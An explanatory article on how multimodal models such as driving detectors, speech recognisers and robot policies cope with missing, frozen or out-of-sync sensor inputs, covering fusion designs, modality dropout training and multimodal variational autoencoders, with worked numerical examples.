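# Robustness of multimodal models to missing and out-of-sync inputs

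## What happens when an input is missing or late

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality. The object detector in a driverless car may combine camera images with data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A speech recogniser may use video of the speaker's lips as well as the sound, and a medical model may take a chest X-ray and the radiologist's text. A stream is the sequence of data that one sensor or source delivers over time, so a car with several cameras has several streams of one modality.

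Combining modalities helps when each supplies something the others lack. A camera image shows what an object is but gives its distance only indirectly, while a LiDAR measures the distance but gives much less detail about the object. Designers usually train multimodal models on examples in which every stream is present and correctly aligned in time. Object detectors for driving, for example, mostly learn from prerecorded, numbered and labelled frames. *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts et al., 2025) points out that these detectors therefore rely on samples that are simultaneous and immediately available, and have no built-in way to handle anything else.

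*Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor malfunctions, hardware limits, privacy restrictions, interference and failed transmissions among the causes of missing inputs. One of its examples is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, whose inclinometer (a tilt sensor) failed after extreme temperature cycles on Mars. NASA sent a software patch that changed how the navigation algorithms start up. Most systems have to manage without a custom patch. Their robustness is how well their output holds up despite such failures at inference time, when the trained model is in use.

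### How a model combines its inputs

Most multimodal models begin with encoders, networks that turn the raw data of one modality into features, which are lists of numbers that keep what matters for the task. Fusion is the step that combines information from several modalities.

The simplest way to combine inputs is concatenation, which joins their feature lists end to end and passes the result to the next layer. That layer has a fixed weight for each position, learned when every position was filled.

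Gating adds multipliers that change with the input. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, built a gate for guessing a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. With poster features $x_v$ and text features $x_t$, it computes

$$h_v = \tanh(W_v x_v), \quad h_t = \tanh(W_t x_t), \quad z = \sigma(W_z [x_v, x_t]), \quad h = z * h_v + (1-z) * h_t$$

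The $W$s are learned weights, $[x_v, x_t]$ is the concatenated list, and $\sigma$ maps its argument into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry of $z$ sets the mix of poster and text in the output, with values near 1 favoring the poster and values near 0 favoring the text. Because $z$ depends on both modalities, a fault in either one also disturbs the weighting of the other.

Cross-attention lets features of one modality take a weighted average of features of another, with weights computed from their similarity. In the version that Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences*, use to pass information from a modality $\beta$ to a modality $\alpha$, element $i$ of $\alpha$ receives

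$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

If $\alpha$ is text and $\beta$ is video, each word $i$ produces a query $q_i$, and each video frame $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All three are lists of numbers. The product of a query and a key measures how well the word and frame match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps these scores in a moderate range, and the fraction on the right, the softmax, turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, a word with scaled scores of 2 and 0 against two frames receives about 0.88 times the first frame's value plus 0.12 times the second's. The word and frame can come from different time steps, which Tsai and colleagues wanted because a frown may relate to a word the speaker said some time before.

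Where a model fuses its inputs matters as much as how, and the least confusing names for fusion go by its position in the network. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data and feeds them to one encoder; middle fusion joins features from separate encoders; late fusion joins finished predictions, such as by averaging them. Li and Tang (2024), in *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion*, call these data-level, feature-level and output-level fusion. Other authors are less consistent. Arevalo and colleagues call all fusion of features "early", while *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) uses "late embedding fusion" for joining encoder outputs just before a shared classifier, which is middle fusion by position. Li and Tang add that many recent models fuse at several depths, which has blurred the old boundaries.

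Early fusion gives the model all the available data, as Finkenzeller and colleagues explain, but it requires inputs in compatible formats and takes a lot of computation. Late fusion takes less computation but discards detail before combining the modalities. It also handles a missing input more easily, because a system that averages three predictions can average the remaining two.

That advantage is easy to lose. *PULSE* (2026), which presents a dataset of daily activities, includes a gated late fusion method in which a small network uses the predictions from all modalities to set the weight of each, so a missing prediction distorts the weights of the others. Finkenzeller and colleagues also describe multi-stage fusion, in which a detection in the camera image determines which LiDAR points to examine. If the camera frame is missing or old, the second stage searches the wrong region of an intact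 point cloud.

### The kinds of fault

Permanent absence means a modality is missing throughout, because the sensor has broken, the cheaper version of the product never had one, or the patient did not have the scan. Intermittent loss means a modality is missing for a moment, as when a network drops packets containing video frames or a hand covers the lens.

Frozen data is harder to notice because the stream continues at its normal rate. Each new sample repeats an old one, so it looks sharp and plausible but shows an out-of-date scene. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulates this with "stuck" frames, which make up 10% to 90% of all frames.

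Delayed data are correct but arrive late. Synchronising the sensors does not always prevent this. At the driverless-car company Zoox, the cameras and LiDARs share synchronised clocks, and the LiDAR's rotation triggers each camera as the beam passes, but processing and transmission still delay some data. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues at Zoox (2025) examined a 30-minute log from a busy scene and found moments when the camera or the LiDAR lagged by one frame, or 0.1 seconds at ten frames a second.

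Frozen and delayed streams both produce stale input, meaning data older than the data the model combines it with. A car at 30 mph moves about 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds. Fan and colleagues illustrate this case with two stationary vehicles seen from a moving car. When the image is 0.2 seconds old, the LiDAR points for the two vehicles land well to one side of the vehicles, so the detector has two conflicting positions for each.

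A clock offset is a difference between the times on two devices' clocks. *Hoi!* (2025), a dataset of people operating objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers, used recorders with separate internal clocks. Every camera filmed a QR code encoding the current time, and the recordings were aligned afterwards to within roughly 10 to 25 milliseconds per stream.

Sensors can sample at different rates even when nothing is wrong. If a camera takes ten images a second and a LiDAR makes five sweeps, half of the images have no sweep of their own. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, use this arrangement to show that simultaneous capture is the wrong ideal. If the system averages detections from two consecutive images and combines the result with one sweep, the images are 100 ms apart by design. Any single reference instant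 is then at least 50 ms from one of them, so misalignment measured from such an instant is 50 ms even when the system works perfectly. If each image also has a timing error of 1 ms, the figure rises to 51 ms, of which only 1 ms is due to a fault.

Their remedy is to define temporal misalignment as the departure from the *intended* relative capture times. If the sweep should fall midway between the two images, its misalignment is

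$$t_{\text{LiDAR}} - \tfrac{1}{2}t_{\text{cam},1} - \tfrac{1}{2}t_{\text{cam},2}$$

For images at 0 and 100 ms and a sweep at 80 ms, the result is 30 ms, and it stays the same if all three times shift by the same amount.

The harm a given misalignment does depends on the scene and the task. In a scene where nothing moves, an old image is as good as a new one. Buschjäger, Frichert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing Temporal Misalignment in Multichannel Time-Series Classification via Minimum Description Length* that a shift matters little if the label depends on one channel or on slow trends, but can be ruinous if the label depends on the order of events across channels. They also devised a check that shifts one group of sensors in time and measures how compactly the other sensors describe it. In four established datasets, the most compact description came at a shift other than zero.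 Noise or periodic signals can also produce this result, but it suggests that some training data regarded as complete were misaligned from the start.

### Capture time, timestamp and arrival time

Much confusion about late data comes from not distinguishing between capture time, timestamp, and arrival time. Capture time is when the sensor took the measurement. The timestamp is the time recorded on the sample, according to some clock. Arrival time is when the sample becomes available to the model.

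Even capture time is usually a convention, because few sensors measure everything in one instant. At Zoox, a LiDAR sweep takes 0.1 seconds and has the timestamp of its latest point. The camera's timestamp marks the end of exposure for the first row of pixels. Radar points accumulate in a one-second buffer that has the timestamp of its newest point, so the oldest point may be a full second older than that timestamp.

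Suppose a camera and a LiDAR both capture the scene every 100 ms, at the same instants. LiDAR data take 20 ms to arrive and images take 150 ms. The LiDAR sweep from 10.00 seconds arrives at 10.02. The newest image available then is from 9.80, because the image from 9.90 doesn't arrive until 10.05. A system that takes the latest sample from each stream therefore combines data captured 200 ms apart, even though both sensors are working correctly.

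Waiting until 10.15 would let it pair the sweep with the right image, but both would then be 150 ms old. Alignment and freshness are separate properties. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures freshness as each sample's age at fusion.

Software usually pairs samples by timestamp. ROS 2, a common framework for robot software, has one filter that requires identical timestamps and another that accepts pairs within a set tolerance. Neither can be more accurate than the clocks that supply the timestamps. If the camera's clock in the example runs 200 ms fast, the image taken at 9.80 s is stamped 10.00 s, and the strict filter matches it to the wrong sweep without raising an error.

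### What the model receives in place of a missing input

A neural network generally expects inputs of a fixed shape, so something has to take the place of a missing modality. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) list the usual replacements: a mask token, zeros, or a learned null embedding, also called a null token. A null embedding is a list of numbers learned during training to represent a missing input, so training must include some examples with missing inputs. For video with dropped frames, Wu and colleagues describe both filling the gap with zeros and repeating the last good frame, which hides the loss by turning it into frozen data.

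Zero-filling, the most common baseline, replaces a missing input with zeros, which can also be valid data. A zero image is black, or a uniform average colour if the system subtracts the mean colour first, and a zero from a thermometer is a temperature. The effect of the zeros depends on how the model fuses its inputs. In the gate of Arevalo and colleagues, zero text features make $h_t$ zero, so the output shrinks to $z * h_v$. If $z$ is 0.6, the next layer receives the poster features at 60% of their strength and nothing from the text.

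Cross-attention has its own difficulty with missing video because its weights must add up to 1, so each word always receives an average of the video features. The formula above returns zeros if those features are all zero, but the full model of Tsai and colleagues adds a position code to every element before attention. A zeroed video therefore enters attention as a sequence of position codes, and each word receives an average of those codes.

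An availability mask marks which modalities are present. *Edge-Assisted Multimodal UAV Localization with Resource-Efficient Compression and Robust Fusion* (2026) describes a drone-locating system that divides time into windows. If a modality has no observation in a window, the system sets both its features and its mask to zero so that the fusion step can leave that modality out. In cross-attention, a mask removes absent frames before the softmax. If all the frames are absent, there is nothing to average, and the designer has to skip the operation or supply a substitute.

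### Two gaps

Accuracy usually falls when a modality disappears, and part of the fall is unavoidable. Sui and colleagues separate the parts by comparing three scores. A model trained on text and images takes the test once with both and once with the text alone, and a second model, trained only on text, takes the text-only test as well. The missing-modality gap is the first model's score on complete input minus its score with the image removed. The unimodal gap is the text-only model's score minus the score of the multimodal model given only text. (Across their 27 combinations of model and dataset, the missing-modality gap ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy.)

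A small example shows why both are necessary. A model must estimate a quantity $y$ from two streams. The first delivers $y + n$, where $n$ is noise independent of $y$, and the second delivers $n$ alone. $y$ and $n$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, respectively. The error is the average squared difference between the estimate and $y$.

With complete input, the model subtracts the second stream from the first, which leaves $y$ exactly, so the error is 0. If the second stream fails and the system fills it with zeros, the model still subtracts, so its estimate is $y + n$ and its error is the variance of $n$, which is 4. Guessing 0 every time would give an error of only 1, so the model's error is four times that of a constant guess even though its first stream still works.

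The first stream still carries some information. Multiplying it by a factor $a$ gives an error of $(1-a)^2 + 4a^2$, which is smallest at $a = 0.2$, where it equals 0.8. No predictor that sees only the first stream can do better. The rise in error from 0 to 0.8 therefore comes from lost information, and the rise from 0.8 to 4 comes from the model's reliance on the missing stream. Measured in error rather than score, the missing-modality gap is 4 and the unimodal gap is 3.2.

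Better use of the surviving stream can improve only the second of those numbers, and in this example it takes only a small change, multiplying by 0.2 instead of 1. But the model has to make that change when the second stream fails and undo it when the stream returns. In real cases, nobody knows the best possible text-only predictor, so the text-only model stands in for it. If that model is poorly trained, the unimodal gap will understate the reliance.

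### Five approaches

Research on the problem follows five main approaches. The first is to train on incomplete inputs, most simply through modality dropout, which removes whole modalities at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. The second is to reconstruct the missing input from the remaining modalities, either as raw data or in a shared latent space, a common set of internal features into which every modality maps so that one can stand in for another. The third is to keep each modality usable on its own, so that the model can produce an answer from it without the others. The fourth is to synchronise inputs before they reach the model, using hardware triggers, common clocks, buffers and motion correction, so that they are aligned like the training data. The fifth is to use models that do not need a complete, simultaneous set of inputs and instead update their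 output as each sample arrives, using its capture time.

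## The case for training on incomplete inputs

Supporters of training on incomplete inputs argue that models fail on gaps because their training data had none. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) supports this with evidence from robot policies, which are models that choose a robot's actions. The policies were trained on complete depth images, but real depth sensors leave holes where they can't measure a distance. Holes in only 0.5% of the image lowered success by 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the image encoder. At a real camera's hole rate, two of the three policies did significantly worse than a policy that had never had depth, by 14.2 and 27.1 points. Training seems to determine how much a policy relies on depth, and the policy keeps relying on it when the data get worse.

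Modality dropout changes what the model has to be good at. Let $m = (m_1, \dots, m_M)$ be an availability mask, with $m_k = 1$ if modality $k$ is present and 0 if it is missing. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on complete input. Training with modality dropout minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{C}}\;\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_m, m),\, y\big)\big]$$

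where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\tilde{x}_m$ is the input with its missing modalities zeroed or replaced, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice the training program draws a random mask for each example at each step. $\mathcal{C}$ is the distribution it draws from, and it contains everything the designer has assumed about future failures.

### A best predictor for every pattern

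Each of $M$ modalities can be present or missing, which makes $2^M$ patterns, or $2^M - 1$ without the one in which nothing is left. Three modalities give 7 patterns and ten give 1,023. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) writes the best predictor under squared error as a sum with one term per pattern:

$$f^\star(x, m) = \sum_{m'} \mathbf{1}[m = m']\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \mid x_{\text{obs}(m')},\, m = m'\,\big]$$

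Here $x_{\text{obs}(m')}$ is the part of the input that pattern $m'$ leaves available, and the mask switches on exactly one term. The terms can differ in form as well as in their coefficients. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) gives an example in which $y = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$ is roughly $e^{x_1}$. The best predictor is $x_1 + x_2$ when both inputs are available and $x_1 + e^{x_1}$ when $x_2$ is missing.

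A single network has to implement all these predictors and select the right one, so it needs the mask as an input. Take the earlier example with two streams, $y + n$ and $n$, and remove the second from half of the training examples. A linear model that receives zeros but no mask must use the same weights whether or not the second stream is present. The best it can do is multiply the difference between the streams by 1/3, which gives an error of 0.44 on complete input and 0.89 without the second stream. With the mask, the model can switch between the best rule for each case, which reduces the errors to 0 and 0.8. A deep network can sometimes infer from the zeros that the stream is missing, but not if zero is also an ordinary reading.

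Training on every pattern of missing inputs for every example would take a lot of compute. *Inference-Time Dynamic Modality Selection for Incomplete Multimodal Classification* (2026) therefore randomly picks a few of the $2^M - 1$ non-empty subsets of the $M$ modalities for each small batch of examples.

### ModDrop

*ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) presents an early and careful version of the method. Its network recognised 20 Italian gestures from video of each hand, upper-body pose and, in a later version, sound.

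They first trained a separate network on each modality, arguing that a network that starts with all the inputs at once tends to overfit some, underfit others and learn false correlations between them. They then joined the networks through a shared layer in which each unit stood for one gesture and initially had connections from only one modality. The output layer averaged these units (as a normalised geometric mean), so the joint model began as late fusion. After that, they freed the connections between modalities and started dropping inputs, zeroing each modality in each example with a probability of 10%. By then, each modality's network could already classify gestures on its own.

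With every input present, accuracy was 96.8% with or without ModDrop. When the body pose was missing, accuracy was 38.4% for the network trained without ModDrop and 92.8% for the one trained with it. When sound was missing, the figures were 84.1% and 92.6%. The network trained without ModDrop still used ordinary dropout, which zeroes individual input values at random, but this was not enough to keep it accurate when a whole modality was missing.

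The gain was smaller when video of both hands was missing, with accuracy rising from 53.1% to 73.3%. This may be because pose and sound don't show what the fingers are doing. The model also saw few such examples in training, since dropping each input independently 10% of the time removes both hand videos and nothing else in only 0.8% of examples. A higher drop rate would help with rare patterns, though in *AffectVerse* (2026) it lowered accuracy on complete input.

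A linear model shows what the dropping does to the weights. Let $S_k$ be modality $k$'s contribution to the estimate, so that the complete estimate is $\sum_k S_k$, and let $p$ be the probability of keeping each modality. Averaged over masks, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_k m_k S_k\big)^2\Big] = p\big(y - \textstyle\sum_k S_k\big)^2 + (1-p)\,y^2 - p(1-p)\sum_{k \neq j} S_k S_j$$

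The first term is the usual error on complete input, and the second does not depend on the weights. The third lowers the loss when two contributions have the same sign and raises it when they cancel, as they do when one stream is subtracted from another in the two-stream example. Modality dropout therefore favours models in which each modality points towards the answer by itself. Neverova and colleagues derived an approximate version of this result for a layer of sigmoid units and concluded that ModDrop ties together the weights of correlated modalities.

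### Whole clips or single frames

When an input is lost in real use, it stays lost for some time. Parthasarathy and Sundaram tested how much the length of the loss matters in *Training Strategies to Handle Missing Modalities for Audio-Visual Expression Recognition*. Their model estimates how excited (arousal) and how positive (valence) a person is in each frame of a YouTube video. It scored 0.522 for arousal and 0.393 for valence on a measure of agreement with human ratings whose maximum is 1. Removing the sound changed the scores by less than 0.01, while removing all the video reduced them almost to zero, so they removed only video during training.

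The three trained versions each used a removal probability of 50%. One blanked whole clips of 100 frames, or about three seconds. Another blanked individual frames, and the last replaced individual frames with repeats.

The clip-trained model did about as well without video as a model trained only on sound. The sound-only model scored 0.284 for arousal and −0.060 for valence, so in this dataset the voice was no use for predicting valence. With 95% of the frames blanked, the original model scored 0.235 for arousal. Replacing the blanks with repeated frames raised this to 0.410, presumably because the expression in a slightly earlier frame is usually still correct. Training on missing frames brought gains of up to 17%, and performance soon approached its level on complete input. An expression lasts longer than a frame, so a few surviving frames are often enough.

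Parthasarathy and Sundaram concluded that inputs need to go missing in training the same way they do in use. If each frame is dropped independently with probability one half, all 100 frames of a clip disappear about once in $10^{30}$ clips, so frame-level training includes essentially no examples of what happens when a caller switches the camera off. It still helped with predicting arousal in some of the clip-level tests.

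### Why a robot is harder than a classifier

If a classifier loses its images on 10% of its inputs, its accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points, because the other 90% of inputs are intact. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) imposed the same rate of loss on a two-armed robot, and its successes fell from 14 in 30 attempts to 2.

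The robot works in a closed loop, so its actions change what its sensors measure next. If it knocks a bottle over, every later image shows a scene that may not resemble anything in its training. A task also takes many decisions. With 20 decisions and a 10% chance of losing vision at each, 88% of attempts include at least one loss. And many policies output a chunk, a short series of actions, and carry out several of them before taking in new images, so one missing image can spoil all of those movements.

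For policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the usual bound on the damage:

$$J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \leq C(H)\cdot\epsilon$$

The left side is how far the policy's performance falls short of the demonstrator's. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the policy's average error in situations the demonstrator reached, and $C(H)$ is how much errors compound over a task of $H$ steps. Modality dropout can reduce $\epsilon$ when an input is missing, but it does not directly reduce $C(H)$.

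How much errors compound depends partly on physics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if disturbances to the system naturally die out, a policy with long enough chunks accumulates only limited error, however long the task. Manipulation is often less stable. When *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) injected small action errors, neither the physics nor replanning consistently shrank them.

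Researchers have nevertheless used dropout in control for years. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) applied it to navigation, where a multimodal policy trained without it did poorly when some sensors failed. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) masked sensors while training policies by trial and error. Their policies coped with failures of cameras and of the robot's internal sensors, and masking did not significantly increase training time.

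### Practising for a lost camera

*Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, MAIL-Bench, and a training method, MINT. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. MAIL-Bench tests these models on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving an object from the sink to the counter, with 50 scenes for each.

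The robot first attempts each scene with all its cameras. If it succeeds, the benchmark replays the scene from the same starting state and cuts off the wrist camera, the third-person cameras (which view the workspace from the robot's base) or all of them. The cut comes after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the robot originally needed, and the cameras stay off. The benchmark measures robustness as the share of its earlier successes that the model repeats. This separates robustness from general skill, which matters because the two models tested, $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, solved only 40% and 45% of the scenes with every camera working.

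MINT trains an existing model for another 30,000 steps. It leaves the inputs complete in 60% of cases, removes the wrist view in 17%, the third-person views in 17% and all vision in 6%. In 70% of the episodes with a fault, the affected views disappear between 30% and 70% of the way through and stay missing until the end. The other faulty episodes have short interruptions. The mask keeps a missing camera's features out of attention, so whatever fills the empty image slot cannot affect the actions.

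While the robot is running, MINT also predicts some of the missing views. To separate the effect of this prediction from that of training on incomplete inputs, Jiang and colleagues trained a version of GR00T N1.5 for the same number of steps on complete input only and gave it the same prediction system. The table lists the percentage of scenes solved with all cameras, then the percentage of those scenes still solved when camera input was lost 30% of the way through, averaged over tasks.

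| Version of GR00T N1.5 | All cameras | Wrist lost | Third-person lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 |
| Extra complete-input training, with prediction | 53.2 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 7.9 |
| Missing-camera training, no prediction | 54.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 15.1 |
| Missing-camera training, with prediction (MINT) | 54.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 14.7 |

Comparing the two versions with prediction is fairer than comparing MINT with the original model, which would overstate the method's benefit because extra training on complete input also helps. Between these two versions, missing-camera training raised the survival rate from 29.4% to 45.7% after losing the wrist camera and from 31.6% to 50.4% after losing the third-person camera. It also raised the score on the whole benchmark, which includes success with complete input, from 0.351 to 0.462.

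The result held only partly for $\pi_{0.5}$. MINT raised its overall score from 0.257 to 0.349, but after losing the wrist camera early, the model kept 15.6% of its successes with MINT and 16.5% without it. In a smaller trial on a physical AgiBot G2 robot, with four tabletop tasks and ten attempts per task and condition, MINT beat the original GR00T N1.5 under every kind of camera loss.

One limit of this training is that it covers only positions a competent demonstrator reached. In each example, one camera's input is hidden at a moment from a demonstration, and the policy is trained to predict the demonstrator's next actions. It gets no practice recovering from the worse positions it may reach by itself after losing the camera.

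### Dropping the dominant modality

Random dropping ignores which modality the model depends on. Shikada and colleagues' targeted modality dropout estimates this dependence during training. Their robot policy receives language, images and motor currents, which reveal contact and force. At each step, the method sums the cross-attention weights on each modality and targets the one with the largest share next. It then zeroes that modality's features in a randomly chosen fraction of the examples, which rises from zero to 60% early in training and returns to zero by the end. The loss also includes a term that rewards an even spread of attention.

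The robot had six tasks: standing a bottle upright, opening a zipper, closing a zipper, folding a towel, throwing away paper and pulling out a plug. Each policy made five attempts at each task with vision intact, and five more with a 10% chance of losing all three cameras at each new chunk. The ordinary policy went from 14 successes out of 30 to 2, while the policy with targeted dropout had 15 in each condition. Losing vision also increased jerkiness less in the policy with targeted dropout. Its commands changed 2.3 times as much from step to step when a chunk produced without vision arrived as when a normal one did, compared with 3.1 times as much for the ordinary policy.

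The difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to be due to chance, but the results for individual tasks are noisy. The targeted policy pulled out the plug three times with vision intact and five times with vision failing. It never closed the zipper, which the ordinary policy did three times.

It is much less clear that the targeting was responsible. A control policy with randomly chosen dropout succeeded only 4 times in 30 even with vision intact, so the researchers did not test it under vision loss. But that policy also lacked the term that encourages even attention. In the targeted policy, this term alone had spread attention almost evenly (0.29 on language, 0.37 on vision and 0.34 on motor currents) before any dropping began, and the shares were the same at the end of training. The control policy ended with 0.95 of its attention on vision. No policy combined random dropout with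 the attention term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting.

Random dropout does not always do such damage. In an action-recognition test in *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (2025), the average score was 57.4 without dropout, 58.9 with a fixed rate and 59.5 with a rate that adapted to each modality. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) sets each modality's dropout rate from the size of its training gradients, so a wrist sensor's accelerometer data is dropped more often than its temperature data. Adapting the rate is a sensible refinement, but fixed-rate dropout accounted for most of the gain in the action-recognition test.

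*ModalImmune* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) destroys a modality's features instead of just leaving them out. In some training batches, an algorithm picks a modality, favouring those whose removal changes the loss most. The model must then predict without it, while an extra loss term pushes the modality's features towards random noise of a similar size. Other batches train the model to reconstruct missing features.

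On CMU-MOSI, a set of video clips labelled for sentiment, ModalImmune reached 91.2% accuracy from text alone, against 86.2% for the best of seven earlier methods. From sound alone it reached 70.2%, against 63.9%. However, its lead was about as large on complete input (92.1% against 87.4%), so much of it may have little to do with missing data. No comparison uses plain random dropout on the same network. The ablations remove the reconstruction module and other components but not the destruction itself, and varying the strength of the destruction tenfold changed accuracy by only 0.4 points. It is therefore still unclear whether destroying features works better than dropping them.

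### What the training assumes about the gaps

All of these methods need the distribution of training gaps, $\mathcal{C}$, to resemble the gaps that occur in use. In the robot experiments, it did. MAIL-Bench cuts off its cameras between 30% and 60% of the way through a task and never restores them, and MINT's training covers this kind of loss. Shikada and colleagues used the same operation to blank vision in testing as in training, and did not test a lasting loss.

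The system also needs a signal that an input is missing. MAIL-Bench gives the model a mask that shows when a camera has stopped, but a frozen camera's entry stays at 1, which marks it as available, unless something else detects the fault. Designers can also train on frozen or delayed data, but then the model needs to be given the age of each input.

A less obvious assumption is that gaps occur at random. The training program hides inputs regardless of their content, but real gaps often have a cause related to the answer. If doctors order a scan mainly when they suspect disease, a missing scan is a sign of health. The formula for the best predictor accounts for this because each term is conditional on the pattern of missing inputs as well as on the remaining inputs. A model trained on randomly deleted scans learns to treat a missing scan as uninformative. The missing values can also differ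 systematically between patterns. In the case that *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) analyses, they have a different mean and spread under each pattern, so the same remaining readings can require different predictions.

Finally, the remaining inputs must contain enough information to predict the answer. In the daily-activity recordings of *PULSE*, removing the inertial sensors, which measure movement, lowered a model's F1 by 9.6 points when it was trained without modality dropout and by 4.2 points when it was trained with it. Removing motion capture still lowered the dropout-trained model's F1 by 14.2 points.

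## The case for inferring the missing input from the others

Modalities share information. A film's poster and its plot summary both give clues to its genre, and two kinds of MRI scan show the same brain. Supporters of reconstruction argue that when one input is missing, the others still carry much of the information it would have provided, so the system should estimate the missing input instead of learning to do without it.

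The estimate can take three forms. The most literal is the raw input, such as a synthetic scan or a generated caption, which the system passes to an unchanged model. Wu and colleagues describe older methods that copy the missing data from similar examples. Some copy from an example of the same class, which works only in training, because at inference the class is what the model has to predict. Searching for nearest neighbours avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation and memory. Newer methods train a generator. An early system of this kind used a 3D network to produce PET scans from MRI.

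A second option is to reconstruct only the features that the missing modality's encoder would have produced. This is easier than reconstructing the raw input, because classifying a film doesn't require every pixel of its poster.

The third approach is to map every modality into a shared latent space. Each encoder then represents the same underlying content in the same form, and the model uses whichever representations are available. *HeMIS*, an influential example from medical imaging, does not fill in the missing inputs.

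### Multiplying the evidence

The multimodal variational autoencoder gives the shared space a precise meaning. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of latent numbers, $z$, from which a decoder rebuilds the input. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over $z$, so it also expresses how uncertain it is. For a set $X$ of available modalities, training maximises

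$$\text{ELBO}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid X)}\Big[\sum_{x_i \in X} \log p(x_i \mid z)\Big] - \text{KL}\big[q(z \mid X),\, p(z)\big]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises distributions that stray far from the prior $p(z)$, which describes $z$ before any input arrives.

The difficulty is $q(z \mid X)$, because each subset of modalities seems to need its own encoder. Wu and Goodman (2018), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the modalities are independent of one another once $z$ is known. Bayes' rule then gives a product of experts, with one expert per available modality and one for the prior:

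$$q(z \mid X) \propto p(z) \prod_{x_i \in X} \tilde{q}(z \mid x_i)$$

If every expert is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $V_i$, the product is also normal. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / V_i}{\sum_i 1/V_i}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/V_i}$$

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, stream A gives 2 with variance 1, and stream B gives 3 with variance 0.5. The weights $1/V_i$ are 1, 1 and 2, so the combined mean is $(0 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2$ and the variance is $1/4 = 0.25$. If B fails, its term drops out of both sums, and the mean becomes $(0+2)/2 = 1$ with a variance of 0.5. The estimate moves towards the prior and becomes less certain, as it should with less evidence. The system doesn't need a substitute value for B.

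Wu and Goodman applied the method to photographs of faces with 18 attributes, treating the photograph and each attribute as separate modalities. Their encoders had about 10.9 million parameters in total, whereas an earlier design with an encoder for every subset of modalities would have needed 3.6 trillion.

Training only on complete inputs would still fail, because many sets of experts have the same product. If A reported 0 and B reported 4, with the same variances as before, the combined mean and variance would again be 2 and 0.25. The error would show only when B failed and the estimate became 0 instead of 1. Wu and Goodman therefore train on incomplete inputs too, by adding the objectives for each modality alone and for a few random subsets to the objective for the complete set.

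### Mixtures and averages

A product lets one expert overrule the rest. If B's encoder wrongly reports a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the combined mean jumps to 2.96 and A hardly counts. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*, consider such miscalibration likely, because modalities differ in complexity and their encoders can start training from different initial conditions. They propose a mixture of experts instead:

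$$q(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_M) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} q(z \mid x_m)$$

Each modality gets an equal share of the probability, so none can rule out values that are likely under another. However, agreement between modalities no longer makes the estimate more precise. In the example, A and the prior together give a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, while B and the prior give a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.33. Their mixture has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.67, so it is less certain than the estimate from either stream alone.

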